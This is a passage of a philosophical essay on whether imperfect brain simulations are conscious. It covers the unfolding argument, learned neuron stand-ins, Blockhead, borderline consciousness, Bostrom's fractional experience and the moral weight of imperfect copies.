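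### The unfolding argument

In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues used unfolding to criticise theories that make consciousness depend on causal structure, including integrated information theory. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. For any recurrent network, there is a feedforward network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
2. Researchers learn what people experience from what they say and do, which are outputs.
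3. Researchers could look inside the two networks, but they can't treat what they find as a measure of consciousness until they know which internal features matter.
4. So no experiment could show that the recurrent network is conscious and the feedforward one isn't.
5. A theory on which only the recurrent network is conscious is therefore untestable. If the theory's supporters accept that both are conscious, they have given up the claim that causal structure matters.

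Kanai and Ma reply that two networks with the same outputs can be organised differently, as the two-bit machines are. A functionalist who thinks internal organisation matters can therefore consistently say that unfolding a conscious system might change or end its experience. Kanai and Ma concede that no test of inputs and outputs can distinguish the two machines, and they leave open whether a persistent component like the y register has anything to do with consciousness.

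These concessions leave much of the argument intact. Doerig and colleagues can agree that the machines differ inside and still ask how anyone could discover that the difference matters to experience. We can't discover this by holding a register at 1. Kanai and Ma suggest disrupting the recurrent pathways in brains to see what changes. But if people then reported different experiences, the disruption would have changed their outputs too, so an input-output functionalist could explain the result equally well. If a simulated person and an unfolded copy gave the same reports, functionalists would have to rely on theory to decide whether both were conscious.

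### Learned stand-ins for neurons

Neuroscientists already replace detailed models of neurons with networks trained to produce the same outputs. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) started with a detailed computer model of a large neuron from a rat's cortex. The model divides the neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive its inputs, into many compartments with 12 ion channels each. Beniaguev and his colleagues sent random patterns of spikes to the model's synapses and trained a deep neural network to predict the model's voltage and spikes from those inputs.

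Simpler designs failed, but a network with seven layers of 128 channels worked well. At each millisecond, it calculates the neuron's output from a fixed stretch of recent input. It runs several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed model, and it accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the voltage of the cell body. It also predicted spikes accurately. If we pick a random millisecond when the neuron fired and another when it didn't, the network will give the first a higher chance of a spike 99.11% of the time.

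That doesn't mean 99% of its predicted spikes are right, because neurons are silent most of the time. If a neuron fires once a second and a network wrongly predicts a spike in only 0.2% of the other milliseconds, the network will produce about two false spikes for every real one.

The seven-layer network also leaves a lot out. It was trained to match a simulated neuron, so only by luck could it be more faithful to a real neuron than that simulation is. It predicts only the spikes and the voltage of the cell body, not what happens in each dendrite. All of its inputs were spikes arriving at synapses, so it couldn't learn how a neuron responds to adenosine. Beniaguev and colleagues say that if the neuron learned, only the weights in the network's input layer would change.

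The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), reports that the network also did well on inputs very different from its training data. A network that worked only on familiar inputs would be closer to a recording than to an implementation.

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, matched the same simulated neuron with a far smaller network. The seven-layer network had about ten million adjustable values, while theirs reached similar accuracy with about 50,000, and a version that first groups neighbouring synapses needed about 8,000. Accurate predictions took between 10 and 20 memory units, whose values fade over time. So the small network carries its state forward, like the recurrent two-bit machine, while the large one computes each output from recent inputs, much as an unfolded machine would. Neither network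 contains anything like an ion channel, so matching a neuron's outputs evidently puts few limits on the mechanism.

Verhellen, Beshkov and colleagues (2024), in *Multitask learning of a biophysically-detailed neuron model*, trained another network to predict the voltage in all 639 compartments of the simulated neuron, which these two networks don't do. The typical error was only 3.78 millivolts, compared with a standard deviation of 13.20 millivolts in the voltages. The part of the network meant to predict spikes directly didn't work, although spikes were visible in the predicted voltages. Someone who cares about dendrites might therefore prefer this network, but one of the others would be the better choice if only the timing of spikes matters. Verhellen and colleagues also gave the network the true activity of the previous 100 milliseconds before each prediction, so their results don't show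 how fast errors would build up if it had to rely on its own earlier predictions, as it would in a simulated brain.

Human neurons seem to be harder to imitate. Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025), in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, report that networks of a given depth reproduce models of human neurons less accurately than models of rat neurons. In a study that Hebrew University (2026) announced in July, Ido Aizenbud and colleagues turn this difficulty into a measure of how complex a neuron is. According to Hugging Face's *FCI neuron TCNs*, which provides their trained networks for 24 neuron models, the index is

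log₁₀(1000(1 − A)) / log₁₀(1000(1 − 0.9)),

where A is the spike-prediction score of a three-layer network. The index is 0 if the score is 0.999 and rises to 1 if the score is only 0.9. The worse the network imitates a neuron, the more complex the neuron counts as being. A design that is accurate enough for a rat's neurons might therefore not be accurate enough for a person's.

### From one neuron to a whole brain

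If the neuron is the right level of detail for preserving consciousness, the internal workings of a neuron's replacement shouldn't matter, as long as the replacement responds as the neuron would to everything that affects the neuron. In Chalmers's terms, such a replacement preserves the brain's causal topology.

A stand-in can even respond correctly to some kinds of interference. *What can a neuron compute* describes an algorithm called TwinProp, which uses a trained network to work out how to adjust the strengths and positions of the synapses on a detailed model neuron. This can work only if the network correctly predicts how changing the synapses would affect the neuron's output. But a network that predicts only spikes and the voltage of the cell body can't predict what would happen if a single dendrite's voltage were held steady.

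That would be a serious omission if dendrites mattered to consciousness. Shapira and colleagues describe models in which a human neuron's dendrites can produce about 25 separate electrical spikes at once, compared with 14 in a rat's neuron. Some human dendrites also respond to either of two inputs but not to both together, which is the XOR operation the two-bit machine uses. A functionalist who thought experience depended on interactions between dendrites would object that the stand-in replaces about 25 interacting parts with one.

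The same problem arises if the neuron is the right grain but one stand-in replaces several neurons. Suppose we want to replace a thousand neurons. We could give each its own stand-in and connect the stand-ins as the neurons were connected, or we could train one network to predict the group's outgoing signals from its incoming ones. Both could send exactly the same signals to the rest of the brain, but only the separate stand-ins would be sure to preserve the interactions within the group. The single network might develop parts that correspond to the neurons, but its accuracy wouldn't show that it had.

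If we keep enlarging the group being replaced, a single network eventually replaces the whole brain. The only part of the original organisation it must preserve is how signals to the muscles depend on signals from the senses. Mainstream functionalists would have no more reason to think this network was conscious than to think Blockhead was. Chalmers avoids this result by allowing only "sufficiently small parts" to be replaced. For a functionalist who has chosen a grain, a part is small enough if a description at that grain treats it as one part.

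If experience depends on the organisation of neurons, it must change or end at some point as the group grows. But the person's reports will stay the same throughout, so this answer requires mainstream functionalists to explain why a mistake like Joe's, which Chalmers found so implausible, is easier to believe when the replacement preserves only a region's inputs and outputs.

### Pelczar's case for the liberal view

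Pelczar argues that they can't explain this. He adapts Chalmers's argument about switching between circuits, using a person called Blocky, whose brain is just like yours except that a lookup table does the job of the visual cortex. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that Blocky's visual experience differs from yours.
2. A switch exchanges Blocky's table for your natural visual cortex. Blocky's brain is now physically just like yours was, so his visual experience changes.
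3. The table and the cortex send the same signals to the rest of the brain, so the switch doesn't affect how Blocky's outputs depend on his inputs.
4. Beliefs depend only on how the brain's outputs depend on its inputs, so Blocky still believes that his experience is the same as before.
5. A sane, sober person who believes this can't be wrong about such a dramatic change.
6. So Blocky's visual experience was the same as yours all along.

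He thinks similar arguments apply to other kinds of experience, and that a full Blockhead would therefore have the same experiences as an ordinary person. He claims only that the laws of nature connect experience to a relation between inputs and outputs, not that experience is nothing more than that relation.

The argument depends most on step 4. In its support, Pelczar argues that our beliefs are whatever is most directly responsible for our behaviour and dispositions, and that the input-output properties of our brains fill this role. He also argues that natural selection favours brains for the behaviour they produce, and favours their internal wiring mainly because it helps to produce that behaviour. Mainstream functionalists can reply that beliefs are among the internal states that explain why a brain's outputs depend on its inputs as they do. On this view, beliefs cause that dependence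 rather than consist in it.

Without step 4, Blocky's case is much less troubling for a mainstream functionalist. Some of Blocky's beliefs about his visual experience might depend on processing inside the visual cortex, so the switch could change those beliefs even though he would say the same things. Extending the argument to the whole brain depends on step 4 even more. When a lookup table replaces only the visual cortex, the rest of Blocky's brain can still support beliefs in the ordinary way, but a full Blockhead has no ordinary brain left, and only someone who already accepts the input-output view has reason to think it has beliefs that could be right or wrong.

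Pelczar is more persuasive when he answers specific objections to Blockhead. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson object that the table is static, because someone has written down all its responses in advance. Pelczar asks us to imagine a demon who, before your birth, wrote down every way your brain might respond. You would still have a mind, even if your brain needed the demon's help to move from one state to the next. Writing the responses down in advance doesn't seem to rule out having a mind. But in this example your brain still goes through all its usual internal states, which Blockhead lacks, so the example doesn't show that a mind can exist without them.

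Another objection is that searching such a huge table is too inefficient to count as intelligence. Pelczar replies that thinking can be inefficient. Our own brains are probably less efficient than some possible brains with the same abilities, but we don't conclude that we have no minds.

If Pelczar is right, the accuracy of a simulated brain matters only at its connections with the body. The judge Christiano imagined, who compares only inputs and outputs, could then in principle check everything that matters. A builder could replace any region with any stand-in whose errors didn't change what the whole brain would do.

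The view is hardest to accept when a person isn't moving. Suppose you sit still for ten seconds and imagine a beach. Your brain passes through many internal states, while your Blockhead's computer repeatedly looks up the command to stay still. Pelczar can say that the Blockhead is imagining a beach too, because it would describe one if someone asked. But nobody asks, so the computer never reads the rows that contain this description, and they play no part in what is happening.

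### Idle machinery and shortcuts

Tim Maudlin raised a similar difficulty for computational functionalism in 1989. He imagined a machine called Olympia that mechanically replays one run of a program, with extra machinery attached that would take over if the inputs were different. Olympia alone is like a recording, but the extra machinery would let it respond correctly to every input, so it seems to implement the program. Yet the extra machinery does nothing during the actual run, so it is hard to see how attaching it could make Olympia conscious.

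Kanai and Ma answer that a part counts towards a system's organisation only if it helps to produce what the system is actually doing. The y register determines how the machine would respond to interference, but the machine also reads it and writes to it at every step, so the register passes this test. Olympia's extra machinery fails, and the rows that Blockhead's computer never reads presumably fail too.

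This affects how programmers can save time when they simulate a brain. One shortcut is to update a simulated neuron only when a spike reaches it, by calculating what its voltage should be by then. This seems harmless, because the neuron's stored state still affects how it responds to the spike.

Deleting inactive neurons is riskier. Suppose the neurons in a deterministic simulation affect one another only through spikes. After running it once, a programmer could remove every neuron that never fired, run it again with the same inputs and get exactly the same spikes from the rest. But the reduced simulation might respond wrongly to a different input, so it would no longer implement the same computation. It's unclear whether its experience would change under Kanai and Ma's rule, because incoming spikes altered the deleted neurons' voltages, but those neurons didn't affect any others on that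 run. Integrated information theorists would expect a change, since they think silent neurons contribute to experience too.

Programmers can also use caching, which means storing the result of a calculation and reusing it when the same situation recurs. Caching the responses of single neurons changes only the mechanism inside each neuron, which doesn't matter if the neuron is the right grain. Caching the responses of the whole visual cortex skips all the interactions among its neurons whenever the program reuses a result, and for that moment the region works like Blocky's table. Pelczar would expect this to make no difference to experience, while a mainstream functionalist should worry that some of the experience would be missing. A large region of a noisy brain would almost never return to exactly the same state, so caching it would save time only if the program treated similar states as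 identical, which would also introduce errors in the region's outputs.

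## How experience might vary with fidelity

Functionalists who accept faulty chips, coarse models or shortcuts still have to say what the resulting errors do to experience. Imagine a simulation of someone with a throbbing headache, followed by a long series of simulations, each slightly less accurate than the one before, until we reach one so crude that it has no experience. If the first simulation has the headache, there are six things that might happen along the way:

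1. The headache stays exactly the same as long as the errors are within some tolerance.
2. It gradually changes in character, for example from a throbbing pain to a dull ache.
3. The simulated person gradually becomes less conscious.
4. Experience stops suddenly at some level of inaccuracy.
5. There is a zone in which it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that the simulation has experience.
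6. The headache feels the same, but there is less and less of it, in the way that there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people do.

Several of these could be true at different points in the series.

Kanai and Ma hold that differences too fine to affect how a system responds to interference, at the level of detail that matters, shouldn't count as differences in anything relevant to consciousness. But this tolerance can't apply everywhere. If every difference smaller than 0.01 on some scale left experience exactly the same, a hundred successive differences of 0.009 would also leave it the same, and the headache would last to the end of the series. Simulations close to the original may have some leeway, but that leeway must end somewhere, and then one of the other possibilities must occur.

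Godfrey-Smith expects the character of experience to change gradually, and Pelczar includes gradual change in the definition of mainstream functionalism. But gradual change in character leaves open how experience ends. A throbbing pain can turn into an ache through many slightly different pains, but it isn't obvious what could lie between an ache and no experience at all.

People who reject functionalism can also accept that experience changes gradually with fidelity. A functionalist might argue that if experience depended on the brain's physical makeup, it would be very fragile, yet people remain conscious despite brain damage, drugs and the death of neurons. A critic can reasonably reply that approximate physical likeness may bring approximately similar experience, and that drugs and injuries do change what experience is like. The robustness of consciousness is evidence that a copy needn't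 be exact, but it doesn't show whether the copy has to resemble the brain's organisation or its chemistry.

### The approximation theorem

Kanai and Ma turn the idea of gradual change into a mathematical condition, which they call stability. Let d_K be the distance between two systems' organisations, by some suitable measure, and d_Q the distance between their experiences. Stability means that there is a fixed number L such that

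d_Q ≤ L · d_K

for every pair of systems in the class we are considering. L limits how quickly experience can change as organisation changes. The theorem follows immediately: if a simulation's organisation differs from the brain's by less than ε, its experience differs from the brain's by less than Lε. With L = 3 and ε = 0.02, the experiences differ by less than 0.06. If a distance of 1 separates a vivid headache from no experience at all, 0.06 is a small change.

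But Kanai and Ma assume stability without proving it. Suppose experience switches on when some index of organisation reaches 0.5. Systems at 0.49 and 0.51 differ by only 0.02 in organisation, but by 1 in experience, because one has it and the other doesn't. L would then have to be at least 50. For systems at 0.499 and 0.501, it would have to be at least 500. Whatever the value of L, two systems close enough to 0.5, on either side of it, will violate the condition.

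Experience could violate the condition even without a jump. If x is the index and the degree of experience just above a threshold of 0.5 is √(x − 0.5), then experience grows continuously from zero. But a system 0.0001 above the threshold has a degree of 0.01, a hundred times its distance from the threshold, and this ratio grows without limit as x gets closer to 0.5.

Stability can also hold without being much use. Suppose the degree of experience follows a steep S-shaped curve,

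1 / (1 + e^(−100(x − 0.5))).

The steepest slope of this curve is 25, so the condition holds with L = 25. With ε = 0.02, the theorem allows experiences to differ by up to 0.5, which is half the range. The difference can be almost that large, since the degree of experience rises from about 0.27 at 0.49 to 0.73 at 0.51.

Kanai and Ma require stability only for a chosen class of systems, so a functionalist could leave out those near the threshold. If an alert person's brain scores 0.8 and the threshold is well below that, a simulation that scores within 0.02 of the brain is also above the threshold. But to use this defence, we need to know roughly where the threshold is. A simulated person would also presumably fall asleep and wake up, and might pass close to the threshold each time.

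Kanai and Ma would add finer physical details to d_K if those details mattered to experience. This helps if the measure has left something out, but it doesn't remove a threshold. In the example, the index already includes everything experience depends on. We could stretch the scale around 0.5 so that 0.49 and 0.51 counted as far apart, but we would first have to know how experience varies there, which is what we wanted to learn from the theorem.

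### Does experience switch on?

Global workspace theory is the best-known theory that suggests a threshold. According to this theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to systems such as those for memory, speech and planning. Once a signal is strong enough, it typically spreads very quickly, which researchers call ignition. If a simulation made the connections that carry this signal slightly too weak, ignition might never happen, so a small error could have a large effect.

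Ignition can be sudden and still allow intermediate cases. Schwitzgebel (2023) notes in *Borderline consciousness* that researchers sometimes measure responses and brain activity between the usual conscious and nonconscious patterns. A designer could build an artificial system that makes information available to some processes but not others. Schwitzgebel's *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)* suggests that such a system could have half-ignitions, which would be neither definitely conscious nor definitely nonconscious.

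Integrated information theory does imply perfectly sharp lines. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, point out that the theory always yields a whole number of conscious subjects, so a tiny structural difference can make a large difference to how many there are. Under the theory, only the system with the highest φs among those that overlap is conscious. Suppose each half of a machine has a φs of 2.00 and the whole machine has 2.01. There is then one subject, the whole machine. If a slight change in the wiring reduces the value for the whole to 1.99, there are two subjects, one for each half.

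Most other theories base consciousness on something that comes in degrees, with no stated threshold. Higher-order theories require a system to represent its own mental states. Others require flexible learning, or the ability to retain a memory trace for some time. Schwitzgebel doubts that consciousness begins at an exact degree of flexibility or after an exact number of milliseconds of retention.

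He poses a dilemma for anyone who believes in a sharp and dramatic threshold. When water freezes, many of its properties change together. If consciousness appeared this way, we would expect memory, attention, behaviour and brain activity to change suddenly along with it. Sometimes they do, but people dream in several stages of sleep and are sometimes conscious under anaesthesia. Neither animal species nor developing infants seem to divide neatly into two groups. Alternatively, consciousness could appear suddenly while almost nothing else changes. It would then have little to do with the processes thought to produce it or the evidence we use to detect it, and it would have little effect on behaviour.

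Schwitzgebel's argument is strong against the claim he is targeting, that there is *always* a sharp line. It is less reassuring for someone building a simulation, because a steep transition, like the rat cortex model's switch to synchronised bursts, can cause as much trouble as a sharp one.

Experience might also begin suddenly but with a minimal amount, as having a single penny is different from having no money. Schwitzgebel calls this the Luminous Penny View. On this view, the simulated headache could fade by degrees to a speck of experience and then disappear. But it is hard to find a system that would have just a speck. A lizard has complex vision, so if it has visual experience at all, that experience is probably much richer than a tiny grey dot. The same reasoning applies to ants and snails, and it led Chalmers towards the idea that the simplest systems, such as a thermostat, have the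 simplest experience.

If every connection in a simulated brain were somewhat inaccurate, billions of simulated neurons would still be processing colours, shapes and sounds. It is hard to see why this activity should produce only a tiny amount of experience. A gradual loss of experience is more plausible if the simulation loses whole abilities one at a time, but then the kind of experience would change as well as the amount.

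### Borderline cases

Schwitzgebel thinks consciousness is vague, like baldness. Some people are definitely bald and others definitely aren't, but no exact number of hairs marks where baldness begins, and some people are in between. He argues for this by elimination. Either nothing is conscious, or everything is, or a sharp line separates the systems that are from those that aren't, or there are borderline cases. He rejects a sharp line, so he thinks anyone who believes some things are conscious and others aren't should accept borderline cases. Even people who think electrons are conscious usually have to draw a line somewhere, unless they also think every scattered collection of electrons is conscious.

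In a borderline case of consciousness, it isn't definitely true that there is anything it is like to be the system. This is different from having a hazy experience. Someone who has just woken up and doesn't know where they are is definitely having an experience, though a confused one.

Many philosophers find borderline experience inconceivable. However faint an experience we try to imagine, we seem to imagine either some experience or none. Schwitzgebel replies that the demand to imagine a borderline case contradicts itself, because we would have to imagine what it is definitely like to be in a state that isn't definitely like anything. If we looked at a crowd through a filter that showed only people who were definitely bald, we wouldn't see any borderline cases, but we shouldn't conclude that there weren't any.

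Michael Antony and Jonathan Simon have developed the objection further. Antony argues that to understand a vague concept, we must be able to imagine a series of cases that runs from one side to the other. For baldness, we imagine people with more and more hair. For consciousness, there seems to be no similar feature to vary. It can't be having a point of view, since anything with a point of view is already conscious. It can't be physical structure either, because our concept of consciousness doesn't specify what physical structure consciousness requires. Simon argues similarly that if "conscious" were vague, someone could describe a borderline case in a way that showed any competent speaker why it was borderline. Familiar examples, such as falling asleep or hearing a sound fade, are all compatible with an exact point at which experience stops.

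Schwitzgebel answers that these arguments show at most that our concept of consciousness is incomplete. People in 1500 had concepts of gold and life that picked out real things, though they might have been wrong about which had sharp boundaries. This answer seems fair if we already have good reason to expect borderline cases, but it won't persuade someone who thinks introspection reveals the whole nature of experience.

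Another objection is that no experience seems closer to the border of consciousness than any other. A man with thin hair is closer to being bald than a man with thick hair, but hearing a faint sound is just as clearly a conscious experience as hearing a loud one. Schwitzgebel suggests that some vague concepts work like this. Cars, buses and bicycles are equally clear examples of vehicles, yet it's unclear whether a piece of cardboard used as a sled is a vehicle. If consciousness is similar, a slightly inaccurate simulation could be just as clearly conscious as the original brain, while a much less accurate one could be a borderline case.

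David Papineau thinks the word "conscious" is indeterminate in another way. He imagines people who have a word for whale oil. Traders then bring them a petroleum product that looks and works the same. There may be no fact about whether the old word applies to the new product, because nobody ever had to decide whether the word referred to the oil's origin or its use. Similarly, Papineau thinks nothing settles whether "conscious" refers to a biological state of the brain or to the functional state that has always accompanied it. A silicon copy of a person would have only the functional state, so it would be a vague case of consciousness.

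On this view, making a simulation more accurate wouldn't settle whether it was conscious, since even a perfect simulation would lack the biological state. Schwitzgebel is less sure that this kind of indeterminacy exists. He thinks experiences share an obvious property, and that the word "consciousness" refers to that property whether or not we know its physical basis.

Michael Tye used to hold that consciousness is vague, but now thinks we face a paradox. A review of his book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* explains that if consciousness depends on something like activity in a global workspace, any exact cut-off would be arbitrary, so there must be borderline cases. But Tye finds borderline cases inconceivable. His solution is that all matter has a sharp, intrinsic property, which he calls consciousness*, and that a thing is conscious when matter with this property has the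 right organisation. Whether something has the right organisation can be vague. Since a computer's matter would have consciousness* too, the accuracy of a simulation could still determine whether it was conscious. Schwitzgebel objects that Tye has added a new basic property to nature to pass a test of conceivability that we should reject anyway.

### Whether experience is too exact to be computational

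Some critics think that vagueness counts against functionalism itself. They argue as follows:

1. It is always an exact matter whether a system has an experience and what the experience is like.
2. It isn't always an exact matter whether a physical system is in a given computational state. For example, a transistor halfway between its 0 state and its 1 state isn't definitely in either.
3. If experience depended only on computational states, then it would sometimes be inexact too.
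4. So experience doesn't depend only on computational states.

These critics conclude that experience must depend on exact physical properties, perhaps properties of fundamental particles or fields.

In *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness*, Antony argues that if our concept of a conscious state is both sharp and correct, then common versions of functionalism, dualism, and the view that experiences are brain states are all false. All three connect experience to complex physical or functional properties. A physical description like "the firing of these neurons" has vague boundaries as well, so a critic can't use this argument to show that brain tissue is better suited to consciousness than silicon.

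Functionalists can reject (1), as Schwitzgebel would. The critics find it absurd that there could be no fact about whether someone is having an experience. It does seem absurd when we consider our own present experience, but a person wondering whether they are conscious is a clear case of consciousness. The borderline cases would be systems that probably can't wonder about anything, or people in states they can't clearly remember.

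A different reply is that a working computer almost never enters the vague states. Engineers design transistors to spend as little time as possible between 0 and 1, and if a machine often got stuck there, we wouldn't describe it as running the program. This makes the problem rare, but critics can say it still exists in principle. A cosmic ray could knock a component into an in-between state, and there would have to be some fact about what happened to the experience.

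A functionalist who accepts (1) can best reply that the terms "0" and "1" only roughly summarize exact causal facts. At any moment a transistor has a certain probability of affecting the next component in a certain way, and that probability can be exact even when the transistor is halfway between its two states. Experience could depend on facts like these and change smoothly as they change. The critics usually accept that there need be no sharp boundary if physical states and experiences both vary continuously and an exact rule connects them. A functionalist who replies this way gives up the idea that experience depends only on which program a system is running, and lets it also depend on how reliably the system runs the program.

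### A fraction of an experience

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that lower fidelity would reduce the amount of experience without changing how the experience feels. He assumes that a suitable program could make a computer conscious, and argues that two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences, not one. If they shared a single experience, there would be nothing wrong with copying a brain in severe pain, because the copy would add no pain to the world. And if the universe is infinite, every possible brain state probably exists somewhere already, so on that view nothing we did could cause any pain.

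Bostrom then imagines a computer made of copper wires running a conscious program. If we slide a sheet of insulation down the middle of every wire and component and separate the two halves, we get two computers running the same program, and so two experiences. He thinks the second experience appears when the insulation goes in, because each half then works independently. Before that, if something blocked part of a wire, the current could flow around it through the other half.

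We could insulate the computer one component at a time. At some stage, enough of it would be duplicated to produce a second copy of part of the experience. Or we could insulate all the components at once but imperfectly, so that at any moment a signal can cross each gap with probability P. If P is 1, there is one computer, and if P is 0, there are two. If P is in between, there could be a very rare run in which no signal crosses and the halves act independently by chance. Bostrom asks whether there might then be, say, 1.78 experiences.

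He shows that the same problem arises for a single computer with unreliable parts. Suppose an AND gate follows its rule 95% of the time and otherwise gives a random output. A computer made of such gates will usually go wrong, but occasionally every gate will happen to give the right output. Bostrom distinguishes three versions of this lucky run:

- Each gate has a reliable core that a chance device sometimes disables, but on this run the devices don't disable any of them. Bostrom thinks the computer really runs the program.
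- The devices disable some of the cores, but happen to produce the outputs that the cores would have produced. In this case the computer only mimics the program.
- The gates have no reliable core. Each simply has a 99% chance of giving the right output, whatever its inputs, and on this run they all do.

Bostrom's argument for fractional experiences uses the gates without a core. We can imagine a series of computers whose gates are less and less reliable, from perfect gates to gates whose outputs have nothing to do with their inputs. For each computer, we consider a run in which every output happens to be right. The first computer runs the program and the last one doesn't. Since all the gates get worse together, experience can't disappear one piece at a time. Bostrom also finds it implausible that experience would vanish at some exact level of reliability. He concludes that the amount of experience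 declines smoothly, so a computer in the middle of the series might produce 0.85 of a mind.

According to Bostrom, if a pain shrank from 1 unit to 0.3 units but felt just the same, there would be less pain in exactly the same sense as when one person has it instead of two.

One could instead say that there is no fact about whether computers in the middle of the series run the program. Bostrom replies that we could still use fractions to make our concept of a mind more precise. Schwitzgebel and Nelson treat indeterminacy and fractional subjects as different possibilities. If a workspace of size 1,000 produced no conscious subject and one of size 2,000 produced exactly one, then a workspace of size 1,500 might definitely produce half a subject, or it might be indeterminate whether it produced one. They defend only the claim that at least one of these can happen. They admit that it's not obvious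 what would make a system 0.8 of a subject rather than some other fraction, and Bostrom gives no formula for calculating the amount of experience from the reliability of the gates.

They also think the number of subjects can fall between one and two, for example when surgeons slowly join two brains. So if a simulation left out many of the connections between the brain's hemispheres, it might be unclear whether it contained one subject or two.

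Bostrom's example differs from an ordinary imperfect simulation because his computer goes through exactly the right states, but only by luck. With gates that are right 99% of the time, the chance of completing 1,000 operations without an error is about 1 in 23,000, so such a run would almost certainly not last long enough to simulate a brain. Most imperfect simulations have very reliable parts but run a program that doesn't quite match the brain. On Bostrom's view, such a simulation would presumably have one whole experience, slightly different in character from the original brain's.

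A computer's fidelity also depends on which program it is compared with. Gates that are right 99% of the time run a program without errors unreliably, but they perfectly run a program whose rules include a 1% chance of error. Depending on the program chosen, the computer might have 0.85 of one experience or a whole unit of another. The same problem arises for brains, whose synapses often fail to release neurotransmitter. If every failure counted as unreliability, ordinary people might have only a fraction of the experience of a more reliable machine. A functionalist can avoid this by treating the failures as part of the brain's computation, but would then need to explain why the gates' errors aren't also part of the computer's.

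Bostrom applies his idea to Joe, Chalmers's patient with half his neurons replaced by chips. If only the amount of experience declined, red would still look bright red to Joe, and he would be right to say so. Bostrom concludes that this undermines Chalmers's argument, though not necessarily the principle it supports. But Bostrom's argument gives no reason to expect a decline if the chips worked as reliably as neurons. If they were less reliable, his view would suggest a decline, and nothing Joe said could reveal it.

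Everyday examples don't help settle whether experience can vary in amount. When people fall asleep or have an anaesthetic, their experience becomes more fragmented, so its character changes. Bostrom accepts that we can't tell whether its amount changes too.

### The moral weight of an imperfect copy

If Bostrom is right, running an unreliable simulation of someone in pain is less bad than running a reliable one, other things being equal. If the unreliable simulation contained three-tenths as much pain, that pain would count for three-tenths as much, and ten such simulations would contain as much pain as three reliable ones. He expects that people may one day build systems for which these fractions matter ethically.

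In an essay on which minds deserve our concern, Tomasik (2013) starts from a different principle, that two versions of your brain deserve equal moral weight if you can't tell from the inside which one you are. On this principle, it doesn't matter whether the brain is made of neurons or chips, or how the parts that don't contribute to consciousness work. Replacing an unconscious process hardly matters if the replacement sends almost the same signals to the rest of the brain.

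In 2016 Tomasik added that the principle was slightly inadequate, partly because it leaves open how much detail a copy needs. A simulation might leave out quantum mechanics but behave like you at a higher level, or it might be a tiny model that captures only your general behaviour and has no neurons. To apply the principle, we would first have to decide whether such simulations count as versions of you.

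Tomasik thinks there is no further fact to discover. In his view, "conscious" is a fuzzy category like "justice", and we have to choose what to include in it. He considers giving each physical process moral weight according to how naturally we can interpret it as the kind of computation we care about. An imperfect copy would then matter morally more, the more closely it resembled a clear case. Someone who thinks experience is a real property that a simulation either has or lacks, whatever we decide, will see this as at best a policy for acting under uncertainty.

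The simulation must also resemble the brain in the right respects. Tomasik, a hedonistic utilitarian, thinks that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter in themselves. On this view, two people's suffering matters equally if they differ only in whether they have read the last Harry Potter book. So a simulation that had lost many of your memories but kept your capacity for pain could matter as much as you do, although it would be a poor copy of you. A simulation with a small error in its emotions could matter more than you do if the error made it suffer more.

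Tomasik's original principle conflicts with Bostrom's fractions. A simulated person with 0.3 units of a pain would notice the same things as someone with a whole unit, so the principle gives them equal weight, while Bostrom would count only 0.3 times as much pain. Tomasik discusses a similar conflict over the copper computer. Many people think inserting the insulation can't double the amount of experience, because the computer wouldn't notice. Tomasik replies that no law of nature requires the amount of consciousness to stay the same, and that asking whether "you" could tell the difference assumes an answer to how many of you there are.
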